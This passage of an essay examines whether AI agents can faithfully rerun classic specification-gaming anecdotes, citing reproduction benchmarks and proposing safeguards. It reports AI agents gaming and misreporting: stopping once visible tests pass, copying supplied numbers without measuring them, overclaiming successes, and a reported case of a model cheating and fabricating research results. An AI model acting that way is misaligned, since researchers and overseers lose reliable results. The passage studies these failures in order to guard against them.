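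*PAPERBENCHX* (Wu, Tu and colleagues, 2026) did test some of those models, on 93 tasks from fields such as chemistry, photonics and robotics. Agents had to rebuild an experiment in specialist software. Before accepting a task, experts ran their own solution and checked that the grading could distinguish successful, partly successful and invalid attempts, much as a positive control does. *PAPERBENCHX* then deleted each agent's outputs, reran its program from scratch and graded only the new results. GPT-6 Astra did best, earning an average of 59% of the available credit, but it fully reproduced only 13 of the 93 results. On 71 of the tasks, no agent fully reproduced the result. Agents were better at building and running models than at showing that the results supported the paper's claim.

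Two other findings support this. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) reports that no agent tested on the PRBench benchmark reproduced a physics paper from start to finish, though it cautions that most such tests used older models. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the research questions of two unpublished papers, with six days and $3,000 of model use for each. The agents did all the engineering, but the original authors firmly rejected both of the agents' papers. The agents had abandoned promising ideas after small tests and presented the negative results as findings. An agent rerunning an anecdote could make the same mistake by reporting that five uneventful runs had refuted it. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation that the original authors knew an AI had written the papers they were judging.

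Porting a program to a new platform may suit agents better, because they can compare the new version with the old one. In MirrorCode, another benchmark that Salunkhe and colleagues describe, agents rebuild whole programs while querying a working copy whose code they can't see. In 97.4% of runs, the agents submitted their work before using half their budget, usually once the visible tests passed. An experimenter who has agents port an old simulator should therefore hide some tests from them, especially tests of the collisions or rounding errors that an exploit might depend on.

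Agents also make it affordable to build several versions of an experiment. At $12.21 per attempt, writing the 128 versions that Radax and Rengs tested would cost about $1,600. Many would need repair, however, and an anecdote might cost more or less to reproduce than a conference paper.

A more specific risk is that the classic anecdotes bias the agent's implementation. They are all over the internet, so they were probably in its training data. For example, if an agent implementing Sims's ambiguous jumping score associates Sims with falling creatures, it may choose the reading that rewards a pole for landing on its head, leave out his settling period, and stop debugging once a creature falls over. Rerunning the program from scratch would not reveal the bias, because the code would be genuine and would give the same result every time.

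There seems to be no published test of this risk, but agents sometimes skew results towards an expected answer. Salunkhe and colleagues found that in 9 of 400 cases, the main failure was that the agent repeated a number supplied with the released files instead of measuring it. Agents claimed 128 successes in total, but the grader confirmed only 73. According to R&D World, OpenAI has acknowledged cases of GPT-5.6 cheating on tasks and fabricating research results. Kirgis and colleagues found no significant cheating in their runs, so it isn't inevitable. Human programmers can have the same bias, but it is much easier to find a programmer who doesn't know the anecdote than a model trained without it.

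Kirgis and colleagues avoided contamination by using unpublished questions, which is impossible with a famous story. As a safeguard, the experimenter can separate building from testing and measure whether the story affected the build. The experimenter gives the agent a technical description that omits names and the outcome, along with ordinary results to match. The agent must list every choice it makes where the description is ambiguous, and the experimenter publishes the finished code before anyone trains a learner in it.

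The agent may still recognise the experiment. To test for this, the experimenter could commission 20 separate builds, telling half the agents that the creatures fell over and the other half that they learned to crawl, and then run the same learner with the same seeds in all 20. At $12.21 each, the builds would cost about $244. If falling is clearly more common in the first group, the story has influenced the code, and the rate from either group is unreliable. No difference would be reassuring but not conclusive, since a well-known story could influence both groups equally. A person should therefore also check the listed choices against the first source.

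The risk is smaller for Q*bert because the game itself comes from the original cartridge. An agent could still distort the reward, the controls or the labelling program, which is another reason to run the scripted exploit before training.

### Are old anecdotes worth the expense?

Someone could reasonably object that stories used as illustrations don't need to be re-measured. A teacher who uses the circling boat to explain why a game's score can be a poor objective doesn't need to know whether it happens in 5% or 50% of runs. An invented example would explain the idea just as well. The objection also holds for a designer who wants a reminder to check for loopholes. For these uses, tracing the first source is worthwhile because it takes little work and prevents errors, but retraining sixty networks would waste money.

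The objection fails when the anecdote supports a claim about how often training goes wrong, which algorithm is more prone to it, or whether a remedy works. For example, Clark and Amodei suggested that human demonstrations might have prevented the circling, but estimating the benefit requires knowing how often a boat trained without them circles.

An old anecdote may not be the best thing to measure. The exploit rate of a 2018 evolution strategy on Q*bert is weak evidence about a current language model, so researchers who want to predict how current systems behave should usually test those systems. Old cases are more useful for testing the method. Because the exploit is already known, an experimenter can write the criterion and the positive control in advance, which is much harder when nobody knows which exploit a new system will find.
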